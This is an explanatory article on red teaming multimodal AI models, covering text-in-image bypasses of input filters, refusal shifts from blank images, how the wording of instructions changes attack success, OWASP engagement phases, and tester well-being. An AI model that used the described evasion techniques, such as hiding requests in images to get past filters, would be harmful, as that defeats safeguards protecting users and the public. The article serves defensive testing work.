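# Red teaming multimodal AI models before release

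## What red teaming a multimodal model involves

Red teaming means deliberately trying to make a system fail so that its developer can fix it. Companies that build AI models do it before release, and their testers mostly look for policy violations, which are outputs prohibited by the company's own rules, such as instructions for a serious crime or a faked sexual image of a real person. A multimodal model takes in or produces more than one modality, or type of input or output, such as text, speech, still images or video. Each added modality gives users another way to make a forbidden request or gives the model another way to answer one.

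A user can make the same disallowed request, such as one for help with an illegal act, in text, speech or an image. If the user types it, a text filter can check it before it reaches the model, and the model's refusal training probably included many similar requests. If the user speaks it, a text filter can't check it until another component transcribes the audio. The user can also upload a picture of the words with a harmless typed message. A filter that checks only the typed message will miss the request, which then reaches the model through its image encoder, the component that converts pixels into numbers the model can process. Only a check that reads text in images, or the model's own refusal, can stop it.

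Microsoft's testers found this gap in a vision-language model, which takes images and text and answers in text. According to *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025), the model usually refused typed requests for illegal content but often complied when the testers laid the instructions over an image. Models vary in how reliably they refuse harmful text in images. *Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) compared ten models by pairing harmful text rendered as an image with a neutral typed question, and refusal rates ranged from 61 to 100 percent. For harmful pictures without such text, the rates ranged from 10 to 93 percent.

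*A Blank Image Moves the Refusal Threshold of Vision-Language Models* (2026) reports that adding a blank image changes how often a model refuses the same request. In three of the five models tested, an internal signal associated with refusal shifted before the model began its answer. A tester therefore can't assume that a model that refuses a typed request will still refuse it in another form, even when the added material carries no meaning. Testers can check this directly by keeping the request the same and varying its form. *Omni-SafetyBench* (2025) does this with 972 seed requests, converting each into 24 kinds of input, from text alone to video with synthetic speech and added noise.

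### From war games to AI models

*Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta, 2025) traces the "red" in red teaming to Kriegsspiel, a tabletop war game that the Prussian army adopted in 1812, with blue pieces for its own forces and red for the enemy. During the Cold War the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, ran simulations for the US government in which red stood for the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computer security, with teams that played the attacker against classified systems and reported the weaknesses they found.

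AI companies then adopted red teaming. Microsoft set up its AI red team in 2018, at first to look for conventional security flaws and ways of fooling older machine-learning models. According to *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024), OpenAI has used outside testers on its major releases since 2022, beginning with the image generator DALL-E 2, so this testing has included images from the start. In 2023, thousands of people, many without technical backgrounds, attacked models from several companies in a public exercise at the hacker conference DEF CON.

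Definitions of red teaming still vary in scope. OpenAI's *Response to NIST Executive Order on AI* (2024) covers "harmful capabilities, outputs, or infrastructural threats". *A Red Teaming Roadmap Towards System-Level Safety* (Wang, Knight and colleagues, 2025) defines it more narrowly, as systematic attempts to make a model act in an unintended way that violates the developer's goal or policy. The narrower definition is more useful for policy violations because it gives people a written standard to check outputs against.

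Besides playing attackers, Bullwinkel and colleagues imitate ordinary users who run into a failure by accident. Some failures specific to speech turn up this way.

Majumdar and colleagues complain that red teaming began as a way to challenge a plan before anyone committed to it, whereas AI companies mostly test something they have already built. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer and Sinha, 2024) surveys the practice and argues that presenting it as a cure for every risk verges on "security theater". The critics seem right to question how much a company can infer from having done the testing, though neither objection implies that the testing finds nothing.

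### Benchmarks, capability evaluations and monitoring

Developers run several other kinds of safety test, and the published results often appear together in a system card, a developer's report on how it tested and safeguarded a model.

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions with a fixed way of scoring the answers, so two models, or two versions of one model, can be compared on the same test. A red teamer gives up that consistency to be able to change approach after each answer and follow up anything odd. Bullwinkel and colleagues stress the difference because a benchmark can measure only harms that its makers already had in mind, while a new capability may bring harms that nobody has yet named. Benchmarks also become less useful as models improve. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports results on a harder set of conversations, which the company introduced after its earlier standard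 tests became relatively saturated, leaving little room to measure improvement.

Developers turn the prompts that worked for red teamers into an adversarial test set, a collection of prompts chosen because they are likely to cause violations. A grader, either a person or a model, then decides whether each output breaks the rules. The share of attempts that end in a violation is the violation rate, which papers often call the attack success rate.

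Dangerous-capability evaluations measure what a model can do, whether or not policy allows it. OpenAI's study of GPT-4 and biological threats, for example, gave half the participants internet access and the other half internet access plus the model, then compared how well they did. For OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card*, evaluators tested the image generator on biology and cybersecurity questions written for language models. They had it draw a picture containing its working and final answer, then graded the answer. A low score means that the model can't help much with the task, but it doesn't show whether the same model would refuse to draw a sexual deepfake. Red teaming and these evaluations overlap in practice, since OpenAI also asks red teamers to explore what new models can do.

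Monitoring begins after release and uses real traffic. OpenAI explains in its GPT-5.1 system card that online measurements can show how common a risk is among users and how their behaviour shifts, while its pre-release tests stay close to a worst case. The violation rate on an adversarial test set is therefore a poor guide to everyday use. A model could fail one prompt in ten on such a set and still produce violations very rarely in ordinary conversation.

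### The path of a request

Several safeguards stand between the user and the answer. A safeguard is any measure against violations, whether the developer trains it into the model or adds it around the model. The first are input checks, usually classifiers, which are models that sort material into categories such as allowed and disallowed. They can stop a request before it reaches the main model. The main model is itself trained to refuse certain requests. Output checks then examine what it produces. An image product can hold back a finished picture until those checks are complete, as ChatGPT Images 2.5 does.

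Live speech allows no such delay. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026) describes full-duplex voice models, which can listen and speak at the same time, so a turn may have no clear end at which to inspect it. The system instead checks input and output during the conversation. If it detects a possible violation, it can steer or interrupt the reply, play a spoken safety message, show support resources as text or, in higher-risk cases, end the call. By then, the listener may already have heard the first words of a bad answer.

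A test result is hard to interpret without knowing which of these layers were switched on. OpenAI ran its main safety tests of GPT-6 Astra without the outer safeguards, and red teamers tested GPT-Live the same way. The automated test of ChatGPT Images 2.5 covered the whole system, including those safeguards.

Wang and colleagues recommend testing safeguards both separately and in a realistic setting, because a strong layer can hide a weak one, and two layers that miss the same things may be no better than one. Suppose a model fails to refuse 10 percent of a set of disallowed requests, and an output check misses 10 percent of violations in general. If the two kinds of miss are unrelated, 1 percent of the requests end in a violation that reaches the user. If the check misses exactly the cases that the model lets through, the figure is 10 percent, the same as with no check. Tightening every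 layer also increases over-refusal, which means refusing requests that the policy allows.

### Speech through a chain and speech through one model

Developers build systems that talk in two main ways. In the older one, a speech recogniser turns the user's voice into text, a text model writes a reply, and text-to-speech software (TTS) reads it aloud. Microsoft's red team built a system like this from readily available parts to see whether a language model could run a spoken scam. In the other, a single model takes in sound and produces sound directly. OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2, released in May 2026, works this way, according to the newsletter *Model Drop*.

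In a chain, the text model works only from the transcript. Safeguards built for text apply to everything that passes through the model, but the recogniser's mistakes affect them too. *LALM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested models as graders of spoken dialogues, found that transcription loses information, because only a few words make a conversation unsafe and a small error can erase them. Transcription also removes tone, so a threat and a joke may have identical transcripts.

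A direct model does not convert speech to text and back, so it can fail in other ways. The speaker's accent, emotion or apparent age can now influence the answer, as can background noise, for better or worse. The model also generates the voice itself. Ahmad and colleagues report that red teamers testing GPT-4o found instances in which the model unintentionally answered in an imitation of the user's voice. A chain whose synthesiser has one fixed voice cannot fail in that way. Checking only a transcript of the reply would not reveal the imitation.

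Direct models do not always use the sound information they receive. *The Cascade Equivalence Hypothesis* (2026) examined when such models behave like a chain, and found that they contained information about the sound but left it largely unused. Synthetic test speech may have exaggerated some of the measurements, a limitation acknowledged in the paper. Products also mix the designs. The GPT-Live models, for example, handle the conversation and pass more complex work to other models, whose safety training then shapes the result. Testers can use the architecture to identify possible failures, but they still have to find out which ones occur.

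### Four surfaces to test

The work divides by the model's input and output types, because the skills, test material and possible violations differ for each.

Models that process images and video can miss a forbidden request inside a picture, or fail to detect that a harmless sentence becomes harmful next to a particular photograph. Testers therefore need to try combinations of inputs as well as single ones. Before releasing the Claude 3 models, which accept images but answer only in text, Anthropic had internal and external testers probe them with both text and images, according to its *Challenges in red teaming AI systems* (2024).

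Converting a list of typed prompts to audio with text-to-speech (TTS) is only part of red teaming a model that understands speech. Wang and colleagues point to sarcasm, accents, speakers who switch languages mid-sentence, interruptions and several people talking at once, all of which are rare or absent in typed text. These features are a reason for voice-native evaluation, which means safety testing designed around how people speak to a voice model. *VoxSafeBench* (2026) makes a similar point in its subtitle, which adds "who, how, and where" to what someone says.

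Speech output poses a separate problem because the sound itself can be a violation even when a transcript looks acceptable. The GPT-Live red teamers tested for impersonation and child-coded voices, among other things.

Policy written for text doesn't always settle what an image or video generator may show. A historical atrocity that a model may describe in words can be unacceptable as a realistic scene. A video can also change partway through. Wang and colleagues give the example of an innocuous prompt that produces a nature scene with harmless first frames, which then turns to gore, so a check of only the opening would miss it. Some of the gravest material, child sexual abuse material (CSAM), is illegal to create even for a test, so testers can't use the ordinary method of trying to produce a violation and looking at the result.

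One product can expose several of these surfaces at once. A voice assistant with a camera has at least three.

### Between training and release

Red teaming usually starts while the model is still changing. Testers receive a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, and try to break it. The developer then adjusts the training or the surrounding safeguards and gives them a later version. OpenAI tested GPT-Live before it had any safety training, to get a baseline, and ran two further rounds as the safeguards improved. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* describes four phases of testing in 2024, with testers moving to the real phone app in the last. Early access lets testers see what the model does without safeguards and gives the developer time to act on it, but Ahmad and colleagues caution that such findings can be obsolete once the developer adds safeguards. Testing the finished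 product after release avoids that problem, but the developer then learns about failures when users already have access.

A successful attack shows that a specific version of the model, with specific safeguards on, produced a specific violation. It doesn't show how often users will encounter that violation. Red teaming alone does not quantify the probability of harmful output or the severity of the harm, as OpenAI told the US standards institute NIST in 2024. Failing to find a violation shows even less. If a thousand prompts were drawn independently at random from some pool and none produced a violation, the true violation rate in that pool could still be as high as about 0.3 percent at 95 percent confidence (the upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of attempts). Red teamers don't choose prompts at random, so this bound doesn't carry over to ordinary users or to an attacker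 with a different idea.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes red teaming as effective at identifying vulnerabilities but says that red teams sometimes miss them. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that some problems, such as reliance on outdated information, may appear only in real use. The product also keeps changing after launch, so a test that found no problems may no longer apply to the version people are using.

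## Turning a usage policy into a test plan

AI companies write usage policies for their customers. Anthropic's *Usage Policy*, for example, applies to anyone who submits inputs to its products and lists what they may not do. Red teamers instead need a description of outputs, precise enough that two people who look at the same picture or hear the same recording will usually agree on whether it is a violation.

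Many rules depend on facts that the output doesn't show. OpenAI's *Usage policies* (2026), in force since 20 November, ban the use of someone's likeness "without their consent in ways that could confuse authenticity", but a picture doesn't show whether the person in it agreed. Google's *Generative AI-Prohibited Use Policy* (2024) bans impersonating someone "without explicit disclosure, in order to deceive", but the model's input doesn't include the user's real purpose or the caption the user adds later. A planner therefore has to replace consent, disclosure and intent with things that appear in the conversation, such as what the user claims about the person, what use the user mentions and whether the output carries a label.

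### What the plan contains

Planners usually start by grouping policy lines into categories. For ChatGPT Images 2.5, OpenAI reported results under nine categories, including sexual content, hate, political content and self-harm. It put fabricated or compromising depictions of real people under "other", together with religious figures and attempts to get around the safeguards. For one model, 1.64 percent of the "other" prompts got an unsafe image past the safeguards, but that figure doesn't show how the model did on deepfakes of real people. Planners can avoid this problem by tagging each test case with the exact policy line as well as the category.

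Each case also needs a severity level, because a violation rate counts a mildly misleading picture and a sexual deepfake equally. Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a framework covering physical, psychological, economic and societal harm, harm to individual autonomy, and the likelihood and scale of misuse. Anthropic uses it to guide judgement rather than as a formal grading system, so test planners need to define their own grades. For depictions of real people, a planner might put sexual images of an identifiable person at the top, realistic fakes that could make someone lose money or a job in the middle, and misleading but trivial fakes at the bottom.

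Borderline examples show testers where a category ends. Clear definitions also help automated classifiers. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard model classifies content according to whatever policy a developer supplies, and the *User guide for gpt-oss-safeguard* recommends writing that policy with headers and clear categories instead of as an essay. Developers can change the policy without retraining the model, so a planner could have it classify sample outputs under a draft policy and look for odd verdicts before testers start work.

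The plan should name one person to decide cases that remain in dispute. That person should write down the reason for each decision and add the case to the examples, so that testers don't have the same argument in the next round. The plan also needs a rule for outputs that fall under two policy lines at once.

### One policy line, worked through

Anthropic's usage policy bans non-consensual intimate imagery and impersonation under separate headings, and only the impersonation rule has an exception: "This does not prohibit clearly disclosed parody, satire, or fiction." A label can therefore make a fake speech acceptable, but not a fake nude. Google's exceptions are broader. It may allow otherwise prohibited content for educational, documentary, scientific or artistic reasons, or where the public benefit substantially outweighs the harm.

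A planner could turn the ban into questions that a tester asks in order:

1. Can someone identify a real person from the name, face or voice?
2. If so, is the depiction sexual or intimate? Without evidence of consent, it is a violation, whatever the label.
3. If it isn't sexual, could an ordinary viewer or listener take it for genuine? If not, this line permits it, though the rules on harassment may not.
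4. If it could pass for genuine, does the conversation contain evidence of consent, or does the output carry a clear disclosure? If neither, treat it as a violation or send it to the person who decides disputes, depending on the provider's wording.

Providers differ most on the last question. Suppose a user asks for a realistic, unlabelled picture of a well-known politician eating an ice cream. Read literally, OpenAI's likeness rule forbids it, since the politician hasn't consented and people could think the picture is real. Google's rule applies only if there is an intent to deceive, and nothing in the request indicates one. OpenAI may also enforce its rule less strictly than the wording suggests. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI outlines new image generation rules for ChatGPT*, the company let public figures opt out of depiction instead of blocking all pictures of them. A tester who had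 only the published policy could therefore report a picture as a violation when OpenAI had decided to allow it.

Every prohibited test case needs a permitted counterpart that is as similar to it as possible. If the model refuses both, it is probably reacting to the subject rather than the violation, a problem called over-refusal. The table gives one pair for each type of output. All the people depicted are adults, because the law limits what testers may create involving children.

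| Output | Prohibited case | Permitted twin | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text | An invented statement by a serving official, laid out as a genuine press release | The same statement, clearly labelled as satire | Disclosure |
| Image editing | A photograph of a clothed person, altered so that the person appears undressed | The same photograph, with a winter coat added | Sexual content |
| Video | A photograph of a private person, animated into a realistic confession | The same animation, after the user confirms that the person agreed to play the part | Evidence of consent |
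| Voice | A voicemail in an imitation of a named person's voice, meant to pass as theirs | The same words in the product's standard voice, introduced as a message from that person | Whose voice it is |

The two cases in each pair differ in one fact, so that a difference in the model's behaviour has one likely cause. The permitted case must also comply with the rest of the policy. Changing only consent in the image case would not work, because Anthropic and Google both ban sexually explicit content in general, and a model that refused a consensual nude would be following the rules.

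Image editing has the most awkward borderline cases. In January 2026, after widespread criticism over sexualised pictures of women and children, xAI stopped its chatbot Grok from editing pictures of real people in revealing clothing such as bikinis, according to Bloomberg Government's *XAI Blocks Grok From Making Sexualized Images of Real People* (2026). Testers can easily check a rule like that, but it would also stop a swimwear shop from editing its own catalogue with the consent of the people pictured. xAI's policy of August 2026, as archived by ConductAtlas, bans "undressing or nudifying real persons" and other edits that put a real person in an intimate or sexual context. Under this policy, the shop's request is a good borderline example, because someone has to decide whether a swimwear advertisement is such a context. OpenAI has had to settle similar questions. According to The Decoder,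 OpenAI once blocked requests to make a person in a picture heavier, then decided that the block itself implied something offensive about being heavy.

Video adds the problem of checking consent. OpenAI's video app Sora, which closed in April 2026, let users upload pictures of people only after attesting that those people had agreed, according to Digital Watch's *OpenAI details Sora 2 safeguards for likeness, audio, and harmful content*. Users can lie, but a tester can check whether the product requires the attestation and how it responds if the user's next message contradicts it. Google accepts complaints about a person's likeness in videos that are only partly AI-generated, so the plan should also cover a real clip with one AI-altered section.

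OpenAI's likeness rule explicitly covers voice, so testers have a written basis for the pair in the table. Some other violations occur only in audio and need their own categories.

A developer can also generate test cases from the policy automatically. For GPT-Live, OpenAI generated prompts from its safety policies and related guidance, targeting policy boundaries and difficult cases, and converted them to speech. This covers situations too rare to appear in a sample of real conversations. But OpenAI warns that good results on such prompts may not carry over to real use, where conversations are longer and more ambiguous and users are more persistent. It therefore built a second test set from recordings that users had agreed to share.

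### Deciding what to test first

No team can test every line of a usage policy equally carefully in every modality and language. Severity and likelihood are the obvious criteria for setting priorities, but likelihood is hard to estimate before release, and relying on it too much leaves gaps. If a team spread 1,000 attempts in proportion to expected traffic, an abuse that made up one request in 10,000 would get 0.1 attempts on average, so it would most likely go untested. It makes more sense to guarantee the most severe categories a minimum number of attempts and divide the rest in proportion to likelihood.

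New capabilities can make an old risk a higher priority for testing. OpenAI identified the greater realism of ChatGPT Images 2.5 as a new safety challenge because it could make political and sexual deepfakes more convincing. The policy already banned those images, but a fake that few people would have believed from an earlier model could now do damage. Similarly, Anthropic's prelaunch tests of a tool that let Claude operate a computer showed that the tool could help people produce and distribute spam, so the company built new detection methods and a way to switch the tool off for suspicious accounts.

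Planners also know how people abused the previous model. The Grok episode gives any developer of an image editor a reason to test early and thoroughly whether it will undress people in images. OpenAI built its GPT-Live tests around cases where the older voice models had not yet responded ideally. Such tests can show whether old problems persist, but they can't reveal a failure that only the new model has.

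The first round of testing should then change the ranking. With GPT-Live, early findings led OpenAI to concentrate on sexual content, emotional reliance and self-harm. The model already complied by default with the policy on voice cloning and impersonation, which many people would have ranked near the top.

### Policy vulnerability testing and the OWASP manual

Testing can expose faults in the policy as well as in the model. In 2024 Anthropic described a method it calls policy vulnerability testing, in which outside specialists examine one policy topic in depth. Its partners included Thorn on child safety, the Institute for Strategic Dialogue on election integrity and the Global Project Against Hate and Extremism on radicalisation. According to Anthropic, turning this work into a measurement starts with the experts writing down a specific threat and then probing the model informally. They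 standardise their prompts as they learn what works, and a language model produces hundreds or thousands of variations. Anthropic had taken its election testing through the whole process by June 2024.

An example from that year's US election shows why outside experts are useful. Anthropic and the Institute for Strategic Dialogue looked for situations in which Claude might give outdated information, and Anthropic then added a banner directing people with election questions to an authoritative source. Claude can give an outdated answer without an attacker's involvement, and the answer may not violate the usage policy, so a tester who only tried to provoke listed violations could easily have missed the problem. By 2025 Anthropic was working with specialists in terrorism and mental health and using the findings to revise its policies, training and detection systems. Anthropic's *Transparency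 Hub* (2026), updated in July, still lists the method alongside the company's other red teaming.

Anthropic's method examines one topic at a time in depth. The *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), published on 20 October by the software security nonprofit OWASP, divides a whole engagement into eight phases: planning, reconnaissance, attack surface mapping, exploitation, persistence, impact assessment, reporting and remediation. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explained the phases when the draft opened for comment in July.

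During planning, the team sets objectives and rules of engagement and finds people with the right skills. During reconnaissance, it works out how the system is built and defended, for instance by inferring the underlying model from how it refuses requests. It then maps every point where someone can reach or influence the system and matches known threats to those points. In the exploitation phase, the team attacks the system, including with attacks hidden in images or audio. In the persistence phase, it checks whether a compromise outlasts the session, perhaps by corrupting an agent's memory. It then assesses the damage and reports reproducible scores. During remediation, the team pairs each confirmed attack with a way to detect it and reruns successful attacks as regression tests to check that old failures haven't returned.

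The order reflects the manual's origins in security, where the tester often starts outside the system. A developer testing its own unreleased model already knows what the model is, so it can shorten reconnaissance. Mapping should get more time with a multimodal product, which has more entry points. The developer still has to supply its own definition of a violation.

### How instructions change the results

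Planners also have to tell the testers what to do, and the wording affects the results. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026) reviewed 38 manual exercises and 190 automated methods and found that the instructions varied along thirteen dimensions, including length, specificity and whether they defined harm. One exercise simply asked people to "make the AI behave badly", while others named a single risk and divided it into subcategories.

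To measure the effect, they ran a simulation that varied the instructions and held the attacker and its method fixed. They took five instruction texts from real exercises with human testers and had a language model rewrite each one for three domains: physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy. For each domain, the model wrote three versions of the text, which named the whole domain, a narrower part of it or one specific harm. This gave 45 sets of instructions. An attacking model, GLM-4.7-Flash, wrote 100 prompts from each set and refined them against five target models, for 22,500 attacks. Another model judged the answers, and 20,812 were usable.

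| Property of the instructions | Violation rate |
|---|---|
| Risk named broadly / at middle level / specifically | 18.3% / 16.1% / 17.3% |
| Short / medium / long | 18.0% / 14.9% / 19.2% |
| Without / with worked examples | 14.4% / 21.7% |
| Without / with definitions of harm | 18.7% / 15.1% |

The averages for specificity combine trends that differed by type of harm. For physical harm and harm to autonomy, the rate fell steadily as the instructions became more specific. For psychological harm, it fell from 20.7 to 16.0 percent at the middle level, then rose to 22.7 percent. Against GLM-5.2, the largest target model, 13.9 percent of attacks succeeded when the instructions named physical harm in general and 5.3 percent when they named one specific harm. Feffer and colleagues attribute this to strong safeguards around well-known dangers, which vaguer prompts can evade.

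They also estimate that a typical change of domain multiplies the odds of a violation by about 1.24, compared with 1.31 for a typical change of target model, and conclude that the choice of focus matters nearly as much as the choice of model. This probably overstates the influence of wording, because a model may refuse requests about weapons more readily than requests about emotional abuse however the planner phrases the brief. In their statistical model, the four properties in the table explained only about 6 percent of the variation, and adding the domain, source text and target raised that to 10 percent.

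The results for examples and definitions need particular caution because those properties came with the five source texts, and texts with examples may have differed in other ways that mattered. The testers were also language models, and Feffer and colleagues suggest that a formal definition of harm may trigger a safety refusal. That is no reason to withhold definitions from human testers. The patterns held when they used a stronger proprietary model as attacker and as target, but the attacks were text prompts, so the figures may not apply to speech or images.

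### Open-ended or specified

When Anthropic began red teaming in 2022, it let crowdworkers use their own judgement about what to attack. An open brief like this suits a new modality, where the planner doesn't yet know what can go wrong. But testers may all pursue the same easy failures and never attempt a rare, severe one. Tight instructions guarantee that someone attempts the severe failure, but they miss whatever the planner hasn't imagined, as a benchmark does. Adding examples may raise the violation rate partly because testers copy them, and fifty copies of one failure are less useful than five different failures.

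*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends exploring first and then turning some of the successful attacks into reproducible test cases. Anthropic's election testing followed much the same order. Neither is a controlled comparison, but the order makes sense because a team can't specify a failure it hasn't found or thought of. Testers can explore widely, but the definition of a violation should be strict from the start, and they can then use the written questions to check what they have found.

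Violation rates from a fixed set of prompts can be compared between models even without the instructions behind them, so Feffer and colleagues go too far in calling a rate "uninterpretable" without those instructions. OpenAI ran the same prompts on ChatGPT Images 2.0 and on the main 2.5 model. The share that got an unsafe image through was 1.64 percent on the first and 1.09 percent on the second, a difference that was not statistically significant. The objection would hold if testers had written new prompts for each model. In the simulation, instructions with examples produced about one and a half times the violation rate of instructions without them, the same ratio as between those two image models.

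## Choosing testers, model access and rounds of testing

Two teams can follow the same test plan and reach different findings because they speak different languages, know different subjects and have different ideas about how people might misuse a product. They may also have tested different versions of the model, one with safeguards and one without. The developer has to choose the testers and the version, and decide how often to repeat the testing as the model changes.

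### Types of tester

OpenAI and Anthropic both combine several kinds of tester, and the table shows why a developer might want to.

| Testers | Most likely to find | Main cost | Likely to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Staff | Known weak points and failures that depend on how the system works | Time away from other product work | Harms outside their own languages and professions |
| Domain experts | Dangerous answers that only a specialist would recognise | Fees, and the risk of sharing an unreleased model | Failures outside their field |
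| Regional and language specialists | Violations that depend on local meaning, dialect or accent | Separate recruitment for each language | Problems in communities that nobody recruited from |
| Crowd workers | Failures that people without special training can provoke | Supervision, and many people exposed to bad material | Harms that take expertise to provoke or recognise |
| Automated testers | Many variations on a known kind of failure | Computing, and people to check the verdicts | Anything that the search or its grader doesn't cover |

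A company's own staff usually test a model first. Ahmad and colleagues explain that OpenAI's internal teams generally set the first priorities, because they have seen the existing evaluation results and know what the new model should be able to do. Staff can also do work that the company can't share with outsiders because of legal restrictions or trade secrets. But their time is limited, and *PersonaTeaming* (2026), a study of red teaming with invented personas, notes that red teaming competes with everything else in a product's release schedule. Companies increasingly assign it to policy analysts and product managers as well as AI researchers, and these newer testers may not know the vocabulary of adversarial prompting.

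Outside experts can judge answers that staff can't. Scientists helped OpenAI assess how well its o1 models could develop biological experiment protocols. To a layperson, a fluent protocol containing a mistake that makes it fail looks as dangerous as one that works. The relevant expertise depends on the product. OpenAI prioritized natural sciences and cybersecurity for GPT-4, and misleading images and biased depictions for the image generator DALL-E 3.

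Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge several drawbacks of testing by outsiders. It takes so much time and money that smaller organisations may not manage it at scale. An expert with a business or research interest in AI gets a head start on competitors by seeing the model early, and a successful attack could help criminals if the details leaked. Ahmad and colleagues also expect the work to need more expertise as models improve, since fewer people will be able to tell whether a sophisticated answer is dangerous. However, outsiders reduce the company's conflict of interest in judging its own product, though they probably don't remove it, because the company still chooses them and decides what they may see.

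Anthropic wrote in 2024 that most of its red teaming took place in English, typically from the perspective of people in the United States. Language specialists fill this gap. Anthropic had worked with Singapore's Infocomm Media Development Authority and the AI Verify Foundation on tests in English, Tamil, Mandarin and Malay, using topics relevant to Singapore. When language specialists test a speech model, they contribute their voices as well as their vocabulary. OpenAI drew on the range of voices and accents in its GPT-4o red teaming data to build later tests, including tests of refusals.

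A test can cover many languages without examining each one in depth. More than 100 outside testers worked on GPT-4o, and between them they spoke 45 languages. Unless nearly all of them spoke several, many of those languages can have had only a few testers each. That is enough to notice an obvious failure but not to explore a dialect or a local political dispute.

The crowd workers in Anthropic's 2022 project worked in a closely controlled environment, before the company had released Claude. Crowd workers are useful when the developer wants to know what untrained people can make a model do. They are a poor choice when the company wants to keep an unreleased product secret, or when only a specialist, such as a chemist, can answer the question.

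Automated testers are models that write attacks on other models. In Anthropic's version, one model generates attacks, the company trains the target on the results to make it more resistant, and the cycle repeats. Each attempt takes few resources, and nobody has to review every failed one. People often supply the starting point. For DALL-E 3, OpenAI had GPT-4 write more prompts like those from human testers, then used the combined set to check whether the system refused or rewrote requests that broke its policy.

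### What developers disclose about their testers

Microsoft's *Enhancing AI security through global AI red teaming*, posted on 27 July 2026, argues that finding many of the most serious failures takes specialist, multilingual or regional knowledge, and that no single internal team can have all of it. The post announced the External Red Team Alliance (EXTRA), which supports academic research and brings outside specialists into Microsoft's own testing.

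For the research, Microsoft gave unrestricted gifts to 18 university labs on six continents. The University of Washington received $25,000 (Pistorius, 2026, *Professor Emily Tseng's lab receives support through Microsoft's new AI safety initiative*), and NYU (2026) announced the same amount for its Alignment Research Group. If the other labs got similar sums, the total was about $450,000. The labs owe Microsoft no particular results, which protects their independence, but it also means that the gifts don't come with access to unreleased Microsoft models. The specialist network could provide that access, but Microsoft was still building it in July.

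Microsoft's *Advancing AI evaluation with the Center for AI Standards (US) and Innovation* (May 2026) describes the company's work with NIST, the US standards institute, on shared frameworks, datasets and procedures for adversarial testing. These could eventually make results comparable across teams.

Less is known about testers at Google and Meta. *When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Meyerhoff and colleagues, 2025) cites both as companies with in-house teams, and four of Meta's red teamers spoke at the DEF CON conference in 2024. Hundreds of Meta contractors also posed as teenagers to see how ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI handled suicide, drugs and sex, according to a WIRED investigation described in *Meta posed as teens to test rival AI chatbots* (Constantin, 2026). Those were competitors' products, so the investigation is little help in establishing who tests Meta's own models before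 release.

Anthropic has named several of its partners and the topics they cover, so readers can judge whether their expertise fits the risk. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is more detailed, giving the number of testers at each stage, their languages and their fields.

### The strain on testers

Unlike content moderators, who review disturbing material that somebody else made, red teamers have to get the model to produce it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) points out that testers may first have to research hate groups and learn how they behave in order to test for hate speech or deepfakes. They then have to imitate them convincingly, write up what the model produced and start again.

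Pendse and colleagues argue that acting out harm can be worse for people than watching it. They are particularly concerned about moral injury, which is lasting guilt or shame after doing something that violates one's own values. Knowing that they are talking to a machine may not protect testers. In a virtual-reality version of Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, participants gave electric shocks to a virtual learner and showed signs of real stress, although they knew that she didn't exist. Those who communicated with her only by text were less stressed than those who could see and hear her. The participants weren't red teamers, but the result suggests that testing voice and video could be harder on people than testing text.

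The best direct evidence on red teamers' exposure to harmful material is thin. In *AURA*, Zhang, Amores and colleagues (2024) report a mid-2023 survey of 67 people who moderated content, labelled data or red-teamed AI systems, and interviews with 22. Only nine of those surveyed did red teaming. These nine spent a median of 15 hours a week with harmful material and 1.5 hours a day without a break, compared with 3.5 hours a day without a break for the whole group.

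Across all 67, people with more weekly exposure tended to report worse sleep (a correlation of 0.36), and the link with long unbroken stretches was slightly stronger (0.43). That is consistent with breaks helping, but a survey like this can't show what caused the bad sleep. Average sleep was between fair and good, and nightmares and intrusive thoughts were rare, so most people weren't in crisis. The interviews were more troubling, because some people who were good at red teaming felt worse about themselves for it, since success meant getting a model to produce something vile.

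Testers from a group that the model insults can often recognise insults that others miss. One interviewee wanted a diverse team for that reason, but warned that repeatedly seeing offensive claims about oneself can have a long-term effect. A manager who gives all the racist material to the testers it targets may get better findings but also do those testers more harm.

Software can reduce exposure. The workers in the survey highly rated automatic warnings and controls that change the speed of video and audio. Some tools also blur images, remove colour or mute sound, but these filters can hide what a red teamer needs to judge. A tester can't tell whether a picture shows a particular politician if the face is blurred, or whether a voice sounds like a child's if the sound is off. One worker needed black-and-white images, while another looked at everything unfiltered to understand the context.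 A developer could show the filtered version first and let the tester remove the filter only when the verdict depends on it. For speech, the tester could read a transcript before deciding how much to play.

Some people also benefit from putting distance between themselves and the attack. One red teamer found it reassuring to run prompts from a prepared list because someone else had thought of them. Practitioners in *PersonaTeaming* felt more detached working with a character in the third person than in the first.

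Anthropic's crowd-worker project shows how an employer can protect workers' well-being at modest cost. According to *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms* (2022), the company paid workers for their time instead of setting quotas, because quotas add stress, and suggested that they alternate the work with less harmful tasks. At first it also sent reviewers of the conversations a well-being survey after every ten tasks, or 100 conversations. The reviewers generally enjoyed the work, but they were reading text, so their reaction may not predict how people would feel after a week of violent video.

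Ahmad and colleagues recommend mental health resources, fair pay and informed consent. All 67 people in the 2023 survey had access to professional support such as therapy, but only 48 used it, including five of the nine red teamers. One interviewee called the sessions a waste because the rules didn't allow discussion of problems outside work.

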